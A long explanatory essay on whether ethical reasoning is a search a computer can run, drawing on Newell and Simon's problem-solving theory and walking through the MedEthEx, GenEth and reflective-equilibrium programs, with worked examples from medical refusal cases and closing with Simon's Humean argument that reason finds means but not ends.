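# Whether ethical reasoning is problem-solving that a computer could do

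## What it means to call thinking problem-solving

Cognitive science is the study of how minds acquire, store and use information. Since the 1950s many of its practitioners have described thinking as problem-solving: a thinker has a goal, does not yet know how to reach it, and searches through possible steps until some sequence of them gets there. Psychologists and computer scientists worked this idea out on puzzles, chess and proofs in logic, and they wrote programs that solved such tasks by searching. People also think hard about whether to keep a promise or tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Whether questions like these are problems in the cognitive scientist's sense, and whether a computer could solve them, depends on three claims that are easy to run together:

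1. Thinking is problem-solving.
2. Ethical questions are problems of the same kind.
3. Computation can solve such problems.

It may seem that the first claim settles the second. If all thinking is problem-solving, and people think about ethics, then they must be solving problems when they do. The argument is valid but it buys little, because it leaves open whether ethical problems share the features that let researchers write programs for chess and algebra. Someone can grant that people are always solving problems of some sort and still hold that ethical questions lack an agreed mark by which to recognise a solution. Someone else can grant that ethical questions do have solutions, which careful thought can find, and doubt that a computer could find them, either because the thought involved follows no finite procedure or because it would take more steps than any machine has time for. (Enactive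 theorists, who take thinking to be a living creature's practical engagement with its surroundings, refuse the claim that thinking is problem-solving in the first place.)

Two fields use the word "cognitivism" for unrelated views. In cognitive science, it is the view that thinking is the processing of representations, typically to solve problems, and "cognitivism about the mind" is a clearer label for it. In metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are, "moral cognitivism" is the view that these judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Its opponents reply that a judgement such as "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude closer to disapproval than to belief.

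A philosopher can hold either view without the other. Someone who thinks moral judgements express attitudes may still think that brains process representations, and may expect a program to model how arguments change those attitudes. A philosopher who believes in moral truths may think people grasp them through a trained sensibility that has little in common with symbol processing. But moral cognitivism does bear on the second of the three claims, because if moral judgements cannot be true, we would need a standard other than truth for when an ethical problem is solved.

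### Problem spaces and search

The classic statement of the problem-solving view comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began to program computers to solve problems in the mid-1950s. Newell and Simon (1972), in *Human problem solving*, offered a theory of how people think, along with evidence for judging it. Simon and Newell's article of the same title, which draws on the book's last chapter, separates the task as an all-knowing observer would describe it from the task as the solver represents it. The solver's representation, called the problem space, consists of the states the solver can reach and the operators, or steps, that turn one state into another. The solver begins in one state and looks for another that counts as a solution.

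A state counts as a solution if it passes the goal test. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1975) say that to state a problem is to specify this test and a generator that produces candidates, and to solve it is to generate a candidate that passes. They offer this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for what they do not know, or recognise it if they find it. A person can have the test without having a generator that goes straight to the answer. For example, any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a method that simply produces a winning line of play.

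An old river-crossing puzzle is small enough to show all the parts at work. A farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. A state records which bank each of the four is on, which gives $2^4 = 16$ states, six of them disastrous. An operator is a single crossing, with or without a passenger. The goal test is whether all four have reached the far bank. From the start the search runs as follows:

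1. The farmer takes the goat over. Each of the other three possible crossings would leave the goat with the wolf, or the cabbage with the goat, or all three together.
2. The farmer returns alone, since bringing the goat back would only restore the start.
3. The farmer takes the wolf over. (The cabbage would do equally well, and leads to a mirror image of the same solution.)
4. The farmer brings the goat back, because it cannot stay with the wolf.
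5. The farmer leaves the goat and takes the cabbage over.
6. The farmer returns alone.
7. The farmer takes the goat over, and the state passes the goal test.

The programming instructions for Soar, a problem-solving system descended from Newell and Simon's work, divide a similar puzzle about missionaries and cannibals in the same way, and they treat "failure states" as a separate element. If the solver reaches one, the attempt ends, however close it was to the goal.

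With only ten safe states, a solver could try everything, but most problem spaces are far too large for that. One of Simon and Newell's examples is a sum in which every letter stands for a different digit, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with the hint that D is 5. The nine remaining letters can be matched to the nine remaining digits in 362,880 ways, and by their estimate someone who tested five a minute would need a month. Many people finish in ten minutes or less. They begin with the columns they know most about. Since D is 5, the last column adds up to 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. Each digit they find narrows the possibilities in another column, until they have only three letters left to try. Working on the most constrained column first is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that narrows a search without guaranteeing the best result. Newell and Simon take this selectivity to be the core of intelligence,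 and on their account an intelligent solver needs far less search than an ignorant one.

The heuristic they studied longest is means-ends analysis. The solver compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and applies an operator that tends to reduce differences of that sort. Their lecture illustrates it with the equation AX + B = CX + D, where the goal is an expression with X alone on the left. The solver removes the unwanted CX on the right by subtracting it from both sides, does the same with the unwanted B on the left, and then divides by A − C, the remaining coefficient of X. Their 1957 program, the General Problem Solver, used this method, although by 1970 they had come to see it as a special case of a broader family of methods. Means-ends analysis can also mislead. At the fourth crossing of the river, the farmer has to carry the goat away from the bank where it needs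 to end up, and a solver that only ever reduced the visible difference would get stuck there.

A search also needs a rule for stopping. A solver with unlimited time could compare every option and take the best one. Simon thought that people can seldom do this, and that they instead set an aspiration level, meaning a level that would be good enough, and stop at the first option that reaches it. He coined the word "satisficing" for this. Newell and Simon remark in the lecture that one can guarantee success by setting aspiration levels low, or failure by setting them high. They are discussing how to grade programs, but the remark applies to any claim that a search has succeeded, including an ethical search, because the value of the claim depends on the standard used.

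The evidence was narrower than the claim that thinking is problem-solving. Simon and Newell had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks, all highly structured: chess, proofs in logic, and letter sums. They also reported a complaint they could only partly answer, that the theory explains what people do once they have a problem space but not how they come by it. The way a problem is represented can determine whether any search is needed. Suppose 109 players enter a knockout tennis tournament, and the club wants the pairings that need the fewest matches. There are too many possible draws to search them all, but anyone who notices that each match eliminates one player can see that every draw takes 108 matches.

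Some critics concluded that the real problem-solving is over once the solver has picked a problem space. Simon and Newell replied that, if this were so, people who had solved one chess problem would find the next one trivial, because they would already have the space, and they don't find it trivial. This shows that search is real work, but not that finding the space is the smaller part of the work. In ethics, finding the space may well be the larger part.

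### Problems without a fixed structure

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six marks of a well-structured problem and says that problems have them in varying degrees. First, there is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical process for applying it. Second, a problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the possible moves. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge the solver may gain along the way. Fifth, if the solver has to act in the world, the space accurately represents what each action will do. Sixth, all of this takes only a practicable amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks one or more of these marks.

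Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. At the outset the architect has a budget and a rough idea of the family's needs, but no definite test for a good design and no way to list the possibilities, which run from A-frames to geodesic domes and from field stone to ice. Thinking about the house leads the architect to a floor plan and a structure, then to utilities, and then to a heating system. The heating system must hold 70 degrees indoors when it is 5 below zero outside, with walls that lose heat at a known rate. This is a well-structured problem, and the architect solves it and moves to the next, while memory, reference books and the client keep supplying new requirements. Simon calls the whole design problem well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

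He thought the same was true of nearly everything, including chess, where choosing one move is a fairly definite task but the task keeps changing over a whole game. He wrote that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that well-structured problems are just ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. So he saw no sharp boundary between the two, and no reason to think that machines would need new kinds of mechanism to solve ill-structured problems. He thought a problem solver coupled to a large memory that keeps revising the problem space ought to be enough.

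Simon acknowledges that an architect who works piece by piece may forget, late in the design, a requirement that an earlier draft had met, and that some requirements may never come to mind. Organisations guard against this by consulting more people. He quotes an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments had a say. When their demands conflicted, they met and agreed on the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value.

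That last detail matters for ethics. The departments could trade guns against armour because they broadly agreed on what a battleship was for. The architect's subproblems become well defined because the missing criteria come from physics, the building trade or the client. Simon shows convincingly that a solver can start without a complete goal test and acquire one in pieces, but he assumes that the pieces already exist, in someone's memory or in the world, and that somebody can settle the conflicts between them.

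### A patient refuses treatment

One case from medicine looks small enough to write down as a problem space. A patient refuses a treatment that would help, and the clinician must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient.

On the simplest reading, the clinician has two possible steps. A generator can list both instantly, so all the difficulty lies in testing them. Newell and Simon say something similar about chess, where programs search mainly to evaluate moves and only secondarily to generate them. On a fuller reading, the clinician could also ask about the reasons for the refusal, explain the treatment in other words, wait a day, or propose a milder version of it, which would change what the patient is being asked to accept. As with the architect's materials, no one could list all the possible steps beforehand.

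What a state should include is less obvious. It should include the patient's health and what the patient understands about the treatment. It should probably also include the trust between patient and clinician, since a second round of persuasion might damage it. The clinician cannot predict the effect of each step nearly as accurately as Simon's list requires. The clinician also cannot take back a conversation, just as a player cannot take back a move in a real game.

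The problem also needs a goal test. If the test is whether the patient gets better, persuasion passes whenever it works, and so does deception, unless the problem space marks deception as a failure state. If the test is whether the patient makes an informed and free choice, a refusal can pass, and the clinician has to find out whether this one does. If the test weighs both, someone has to decide how large a benefit justifies how much pressure. Any of these might become a usable test with some work, but they can give different results for the same patient.

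Simon's account suggests that the goal test will take shape as the clinician works on the case, and sometimes it surely does. If the clinician learns that the patient dreads one particular side effect, the case becomes a well structured question about whether another drug avoids it. It is harder to see how a test would take shape if the patient understands everything and still refuses. An architect torn between light and warmth can ask the client. The patient seems to have the client's role here, but the clinician is trying to decide how far the patient's wishes settle the matter. Newell and Simon measure intelligence by success at "stated ends", and Simon held that reason serves ends without choosing them, so on their account the end must come from outside the search. It is an open question whether the case contains a goal test for the clinician to discover or the clinician has to adopt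 one.

### What a computer would have to do

Even when there is a goal test, saying that a computer could do ethical reasoning can mean at least three things: that a program models how people reason, that it produces the answers, or that it is itself reasoning. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A model of the clinician's reasoning should reproduce the order in which considerations come to mind, the hesitations, and the mistakes. Simon and Newell held that a program explains human thinking only to the extent that it reaches its solutions by the processes people use. Their first program, the Logic Theorist, found proofs in symbolic logic, but they thought this showed only that simple operations on symbols were sufficient for the task. They thought the program partly met their standard because, like people, it searched selectively and its success with a problem depended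 on which problems it had already been given. They also admitted important differences between the program's processes and people's.

A program can produce the answers by methods no human would use, so producing them is a separate achievement from modeling human thinking. Newell and Simon noted that the chess programs of their day sometimes grew search trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. If such a program picks the best move, psychologists still learn little from it about how grandmasters think. Conversely, an accurate model of a tired and impatient clinician would have to reproduce the clinician's mistakes, including some bad advice about the refusal.

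The strongest reading, which Newell and Simon accepted, is that the machine is itself reasoning. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a system which stores and manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, and they counted both people and computers as such systems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that when the pair answered an objection to their terms in 1958, they said they meant exactly what the terms mean when applied to humans. Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, and they based it on the programs built so far and the lack of any rival theory of comparable precision. That is a reasonable case for taking it seriously as a theory of chess and logic. It offers much less support in the case of the patient's refusal, because none of those programs had to work out what would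 count as a solution when the people involved disagreed about it.

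## The view that ethical reasoning is a search a computer can run

People reach ethical conclusions with finite brains, limited time and limited information, and they can partly report how they did it. A clinician who decides to speak again to a patient who has refused a drug may explain that the patient had believed a false rumour about it, that going without it could do serious harm, and that a second conversation helped in a similar case last year. This explanation describes steps in which the clinician noticed a consideration, judged how much it mattered, and compared the case with an earlier one. If brains can take such steps and do nothing beyond computation, then some program could take them too.

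The second "if" is a large assumption. Even if it is granted, the argument shows only that a suitable program is possible, not how to write one. Defenders of the view have therefore tried to write such programs, which variously calculate which action has the best consequences, deduce verdicts from principles, learn principles from agreed cases, or adjust principles and judgements to fit each other. People who think hard about an ethical question do all of these things at times, so the programs are the best evidence for the view.

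Calculating consequences was the easiest part of ethical reasoning to program. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) started with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone's pleasure equally. Their program Jeremy asks the user how much each action would please or displease each person, which it records on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely this is, which it records as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. An action that is very likely to delight one person and somewhat likely to annoy two others slightly scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.6, and it is right if no other action scores higher. In Newell and Simon's terms, the candidates are the available actions and the goal test is the highest total.

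A program can also apply a principle by deduction. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) treat an ethical problem as a question about proof. The program has background knowledge $\Gamma$, a description $\Sigma$ of the situation, and a principle $\rho(a, \alpha, t)$, which holds if it is ethically correct for agent $a$ to do action $\alpha$ at time $t$. To determine whether $\rho(a, \alpha, t)$ follows from $\Gamma$ and $\Sigma$ together, the program breaks the principle into clauses and checks whether each one holds, which includes resolving disagreements between its sources. In their example, soldiers want to know whether they may destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. The principle is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an action with bad side effects if it meets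 five conditions, one of which is that it does enough good on balance. Drones and a radar give conflicting reports about whether civilians are inside. The program concludes with fair confidence that destroying the building would not do enough good on balance, so it does not sanction the attack. The team had implemented only part of this reasoning.

Both programs need someone to supply the principle, and people disagree about which one to supply. Anderson and her co-authors thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person could, but they rejected the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. They preferred the approach of W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which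 duty is stronger in a given case and left this to intuition. The team complained that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing, and they wanted a program to find the missing procedure.

### A program for the patient's refusal

Their program, MedEthEx, handles a simple version of the case where a competent patient refuses treatment, in which the clinician can only accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. It considers three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy.

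For every case, someone scores both actions on each duty. On nonmaleficence, an action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the clinician could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent such harm. The scale for beneficence is similar but concerns the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if the clinician believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. To be fully autonomous, a decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

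Harm and benefit each have three possible levels at stake, and autonomy has two, which makes 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues gave the program four of these cases, along with the answers they took ethicists to agree on. They drew these answers from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the intuitions of the ethicist on their team. The scores below are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

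| Training case | Try again | Accept | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A man with a passing virus refuses a drug for his symptoms because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
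| A man refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth on his face, and his doctor thinks he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The program learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for a logical rule covering all the positive examples of a relation and none of the negative ones. Here the relation is "this action is ethically preferable to that one". Each agreed answer provides a positive example, and swapping the two actions provides a negative one. The rule refers only to differences between the scores. If $\Delta_n$, $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_a$ are one action's scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy minus the other action's, then the rule that MedEthEx learned makes the former action preferable whenever at least one of these clauses holds:

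1. $\Delta_a \ge 3$
2. $\Delta_n \ge -1$, $\Delta_b \ge -3$ and $\Delta_a \ge -1$
3. $\Delta_n \ge 1$ and $\Delta_a \ge -2$
4. $\Delta_b \ge 3$ and $\Delta_a \ge -2$

A clinician should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The rule is easy to apply by hand. For the man who denies that he has cancer, trying again scores (+1, +1, −1) and accepting scores (−1, −1, +1), so the differences in favour of trying again are (2, 2, −2). Clause 1 fails because −2 is less than 3, and clause 2 fails on autonomy. Clause 3 holds because 2 is at least 1 and −2 is at least −2. Reversing the actions gives (−2, −2, 2), which satisfies no clause, so the clinician should try again. Now suppose, in a case the program had never received, the man knows he has cancer and has calmly decided against more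 treatment. Accepting his refusal now scores +2 on autonomy, and the differences in favour of accepting are (−2, −2, 3). Clause 1 holds, so the clinician should accept.

On these scores, a simple weighted sum of the duties could not have done as well. Let the weights be $w_n$, $w_b$ and $w_a$, all positive. To get the religious patient right, $3w_a$ must be greater than $4(w_n + w_b)$, and to get the man who denies his cancer right, $w_n + w_b$ must be greater than $w_a$. No weights satisfy both conditions. The team took such failures as a reason to learn rules in logic, which can let full autonomy settle a case however much harm is at stake. But the failure depends on their scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10, weights of 1.1, 0.8 and 1 would give the agreed answer in all 18 cases. The scores therefore show that a fully autonomous refusal counts for far more than the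 one extra point it received, but not that the duties can't be weighed against each other.

The learned rule also gives the agreed answer in the 14 cases that the team held back. Twelve of these follow from the training cases by simple comparison, which makes the result less impressive. Eight follow because a clinician who should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death should also accept one with less at stake, and four follow from the same kind of comparison. The other two are refusals that are not fully autonomous, where going without the treatment would cause some harm or severe harm, but the treatment would not otherwise improve the patient's life. No training case settles these, but the program extended its rule to cover them, and its answers agreed with the ethicists'.

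### Building the list of duties

MedEthEx began with its duties and scales in place. As the architect's house showed, much of the work on an ill-structured problem is finding out what the problem involves, and a later program does some of that work. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014) describes a system that starts with no duties and builds up a list in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a dilemma, enters a case, names the features that matter in it and says which action is better. The program then infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the better action and to minimise any feature present in the worse one.

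One dilemma given to the program is whether an automated system should take control of a car from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the system should leave the driver alone. The features are avoiding collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The program starts with a rule that makes every action preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum required on each duty until the rule no longer covers the wrong answer, and after this one case the requirement on autonomy is enough. In the next case, a driver wanders in and out of the lane for no reason, and the ethicist says the system should take over. No single set of minimums fits both cases, so the program adds a clause about staying in lane. Then a driver speeds towards a hospital with a passenger, and the ethicist adds two new features,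 keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

The program also checks for contradictions. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, an action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. When the program finds a contradiction and the ethicist stands by both answers, the ethicist has to name a feature that only one of the cases has, or distinguish finer degrees of a feature they share. Philosophers do something similar when they ask what the relevant difference is between two cases that seem to deserve different verdicts.

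A rule can still be badly wrong about cases that nobody has entered. From six driving cases, GenEth produced a rule with five clauses. One clause makes an action preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, and another if it is better at preventing imminent harm to people. If the car has to leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian, the rule makes swerving and staying each preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and say that more cases would probably refine the rule. The pedestrian case would certainly force a correction, but somebody has to think of it and enter it.

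To evaluate GenEth, they put 28 questions from four kinds of dilemma to five ethicists and compared the ethicists' answers with the program's. The answers matched 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent, and on every question most of the ethicists agreed with the program. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and without that ethicist the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, so the program had already received the answers. On those questions the test mainly measures how far other ethicists share the judgements that went into the program, rather than how well the program generalises. The most contested dilemma was the patient's refusal, for which MedEthEx had relied on a consensus. The pair reply that a machine is less likely to handle such a sensitive matter on its own, and that machines should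 not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This policy is sensible, but it limits the claim to the parts of ethics where people already agree on the answers.

### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Both of these programs adjust a rule until it fits a fixed set of agreed answers. People sometimes do the reverse and give up a judgement about a case because it conflicts with a principle they find convincing. The philosopher John Rawls thought we should adjust principles and judgements to each other until they fit, and he called the result reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the judgements are views a person actually holds, at any level of generality, while principles are candidate ways of representing those views.

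Many philosophers regard reflective equilibrium as the main method of ethics, but critics have complained that it is too vague to follow. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answer with a version that a computer can run. The model starts from a pool of sentences about some topic, their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. An agent's commitments are the sentences it accepts at a given moment. A theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

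Their worked examples use seven sentences with no particular meaning. One reading that fits the published pattern of implications is the following:

1. A clinician should accept every informed refusal.
2. A clinician should do whatever it takes to prevent a patient's death.
3. A clinician should accept an informed refusal of cosmetic surgery.
4. A clinician should accept an informed refusal of an antibiotic that the patient needs to survive.
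5. A clinician should accept an informed refusal of a drug that would probably kill the patient.
6. A clinician should keep pressing an informed patient who refuses a life-saving transfusion.
7. A clinician should treat an unconscious patient who would otherwise die.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and the negation of 4. So nobody can consistently accept both 1 and 2.

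The model scores each combination of commitments $C$ and theory $T$, given the initial commitments $C_0$:

$$Z(C, T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A A(C,T) + \alpha_S S(T) + \alpha_F F(C \mid C_0)$$

Account, $A$, measures how well the content of the theory matches the commitments. Systematicity, $S$, is higher when a theory derives a lot of content from few principles. Faithfulness, $F$, measures how fully the agent has kept the initial commitments. The weights $\alpha_A$, $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_F$ add up to 1, and in the examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

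Each measure has the form $1 - x^2$, where $x$ is a penalty. For account, each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each implication of the theory that the agent does not accept adds 0.3. The total is divided by the number of sentences, here seven, to give $x$. For faithfulness, $x$ is the number of initial commitments that are now missing or denied, divided by seven. For systematicity, $x$ is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content, so a theory with a single principle always scores 1.

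The search alternates between holding the commitments fixed while picking the theory with the highest $Z$, and holding the theory fixed while picking the commitments with the highest $Z$. It stops when neither step changes anything. Since $Z$ never falls and the number of combinations is finite, the search always ends.

Suppose an agent starts with sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5. This agent believes that clinicians should do whatever it takes to prevent death, and also that they should accept an informed refusal of a life-saving antibiotic. The calculation goes as follows:

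1. The program chooses sentence 1 as the theory. It implies 3, 4 and 5, which the agent accepts, and it contradicts 2, for a penalty of 1. It also includes sentence 1 itself and implies the negation of 6, neither of which the agent has accepted yet, for a penalty of 0.3 each. The total is 1.6, so $A = 1 - (1.6/7)^2 \approx 0.948$. Both $S$ and $F$ are 1, and $Z \approx 0.35 \times 0.948 + 0.55 + 0.10 \approx 0.982$.
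2. The program revises the commitments to match the theory's content exactly. The agent now accepts 1, 3, 4 and 5 and rejects 2 and 6. $A$ rises to 1. Giving up sentence 2 lowers $F$ to $1 - (1/7)^2 \approx 0.980$, and $Z$ rises to about 0.998.
3. No other theory or set of commitments now does better, so the process stops.

The agent began with a contradiction and resolved it by giving up the belief that clinicians should do whatever it takes to prevent death. This is a real change of moral view, and nobody told the program to make it. But if the agent had kept sentence 2 and accepted everything else in the theory, $F$ would have been 1, $A$ about 0.980 and $Z$ about 0.993. Keeping the sentence scores 0.005 lower than giving it up only because account has a weight of 0.35 and faithfulness a weight of 0.10. If we swap those two weights, keeping the sentence scores 0.998 and giving it up scores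 0.993, so the agent ends the process still holding contradictory views.

Another of their examples starts with sentences 3 to 7, which fit the rule about refusals and the rule about preventing death equally well. This gives two best outcomes, one built on each rule, and the program picks between them at random. A person might think of a principle outside the pool, for example that clinicians should prevent death unless an informed patient refuses. The model cannot do this, because the pool is fixed. It also treats all commitments as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say it would be straightforward to give some of them more weight.

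The search does not always find the best outcome, because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95 per cent ended at a state with the highest possible $Z$. Three quarters of these were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. When the team varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 per cent and about two thirds. The team concludes that the idea of reflective equilibrium can at least be stated consistently, which some philosophers had doubted. Their examples support this. The team also goes further than earlier work such as the philosopher Paul Thagard's model of coherence, which did not separate theories from commitments.

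Later simulations make it harder to say how well the method works in general. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. The results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the size of the sentence pool that they declined to draw any general conclusion about performance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model to study whole communities. Every agent was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the community seldom settled on a small number of equilibria. If people are like these agents, a clinician and a patient's family could each reach a coherent view by reasoning and still disagree about the refusal.

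### Whether the programmers did the ethics

The most natural objection to this view is that the programmers made the ethical judgments and left only routine calculation to the machine. They or their advisers chose the duties, scales and agreed answers for MedEthEx. In GenEth, an ethicist names the features. Someone has to give the model of reflective equilibrium its sentences, starting commitments and weights. The first step in Bringsjord and colleagues' method is to select an ethical theory, and in the hospital example they also decided how good or bad each possible finding would be.

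The objection is strongest against MedEthEx. A patient's refusal is often hard to deal with because it is unclear whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and the clinician has to give the program the answer as a number. If the clinician scores the decision of the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds as fully autonomous, the rule is to accept it, and he will probably die. A clinician who thought his beliefs were an irrational fear would score his autonomy one point lower, and the rule would then be to try again. Similarly, the doctor of the man with the growth on his face puts his resignation down to depression, but someone else might think he has made peace with his appearance. Two clinicians who disagree about such a patient can both follow the rule correctly and still disagree. The team planned an interface that would ask users questions to help them choose the scores, but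 the knowledge behind those questions would also come from ethicists.

The other programs do more. GenEth can detect that two verdicts are inconsistent unless the cases differ in some way, which is a point a good philosophy teacher might make. The model of reflective equilibrium can lead an agent to abandon a general belief about preventing death because it conflicts with beliefs about particular refusals. Many people would call that ethical reasoning if a person did it. But the weights can determine whether the agent abandons the belief, and the model does not specify what they should be. Beisbart and colleagues consider three answers: the method itself might require particular weights, the right weights might depend on the topic, or each person might be free to choose. They admit that if people are free to choose, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary.

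Defenders can reply that people do not start from nothing either. Parents and teachers give children concepts such as harm and promise, explain what was wrong with pushing a sister or breaking a toy, and give them some idea of what matters more. When an adult applies these lessons to a new case, we do not say that the adult's parents did the reasoning. Nor do we say that programmers play their program's chess games because they supplied the rules. Every reasoner needs premises, and defenders are right that a reasoner can get them from someone else and still reason.

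But upbringing gives people more than a fixed set of inputs, because people can later use some of what they have learned to criticise the rest. Anderson and colleagues mention, for example, that respect for autonomy joined the list of duties in medical ethics as medicine moved away from a paternalistic model, in which the clinician decided what was best. If someone had built MedEthEx before this change, with scores for harm and benefit only, every consideration it could represent would have favoured trying again with the religious patient. If ethicists had then insisted that the clinician should accept his refusal, the program could not have found a rule of its usual form to fit their answer, because a clause loose enough to favour an action that does worse on both duties would favour every action over every other. This failure could have shown that something was missing from the program's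 list, but not that the missing duty was respect for the patient's own decision.

Defenders may say that only small programs have this limit, and that a larger one could propose new duties and test them. The example doesn't rule that out, and systems that learn from large amounts of human writing do pick up on features nobody listed for them, though without stating principles. Someone would still have to decide what to test the proposed duties against. GenEth tests its rules against the verdicts of ethicists, and in the imagined case those verdicts had to change before the program could detect a problem.

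## The view that reason finds means but not ends

Herbert Simon did as much as anyone to establish that thinking is problem-solving, but he denied that reasoning could supply a person's ultimate ends. If he was right, reasoning has this limit in humans and computers alike, so programs that learn duties from ethicists will always depend on someone else's values, however large the programs become.

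Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, traces the idea to a paper Simon wrote as an undergraduate in the 1930s about how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce money between competing aims. Simon realised that the choice of values determined what the facts meant. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he treated every decision as resting on factual premises, which describe the world, and value or ethical premises, which concern what someone ought to bring about. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, quotes Simon's definition of values as "ought's, however certain" and facts as "is'es, however conjectural", so the distinction does not depend on certainty. The book gives the example of a park foreman choosing between cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. The time it takes to mow a lawn would be a factual premise. The judgement that a tidy lawn matters more than a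 smooth road would be a value premise, which the foreman could not establish by measuring how long the work takes.

The fullest statement of this view is Simon's *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). Simon argues that all reasoning starts from premises, and that no accepted rule of inference leads from premises that only describe facts to a conclusion about what someone should do. Any proof of a value therefore needs another value as a premise. Reasoning helps people reach their goals but is of little use in choosing them, so he compares it to a hired gun who will work for any goal, good or bad.

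To illustrate this, Simon recommends reading Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as if preparing for a debate. Most readers will dispute Hitler's factual claims, above all that Jews and Marxists had caused Europe's economic troubles. But if they accept these claims for the sake of argument, Simon says, much of the Nazi programme fits the aim of making Germans safe and prosperous, which is not evil in itself. The remaining objections are to whom Hitler counted as "we" and what he was willing to do to everyone else. Simon regards the boundary of "we" as a basic assumption about good and evil, which better facts and logic cannot correct in any straightforward way. Reasoning can expose a conflict between helping one's own people and not harming others, but he concludes that the main defence against Nazism had to be contrary values and factual beliefs.

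He thought that people can sometimes argue about values, because most of the things people say they should do are subgoals, which serve some further goal. Living within your income is a subgoal, for example, and a student may do well to borrow money to finish a degree, because the debt is an investment. People can also argue about a value if pursuing it affects their other values. A good deal of medical ethics consists of arguments of these kinds. A clinician who wants every patient to complete a course of treatment can ask what completing it is for, and drop the aim for a patient it would not help.

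### Hume's argument

The argument goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how one could follow from the other. He also held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, because it only uncovers facts and shows what leads to what, while desires supply the aims. On his account, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person chooses means that will not achieve it.

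In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he says illness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he does not avoid pain for the sake of anything else.

With the implicit steps filled in, the argument that Simon inherited runs as follows:

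1. Reasoning reaches conclusions only from premises.
2. Premises that merely describe the world never yield a conclusion about what someone should pursue.
3. So an argument for pursuing an end needs at least one premise about what is worth pursuing.
4. Either the reasoner has an argument for that premise, which will need another premise of the same kind, or the reasoner accepts it without argument.
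5. A chain of arguments cannot go back forever.
6. So every chain of reasoning about ends starts from an end that the reasoner accepted without argument.

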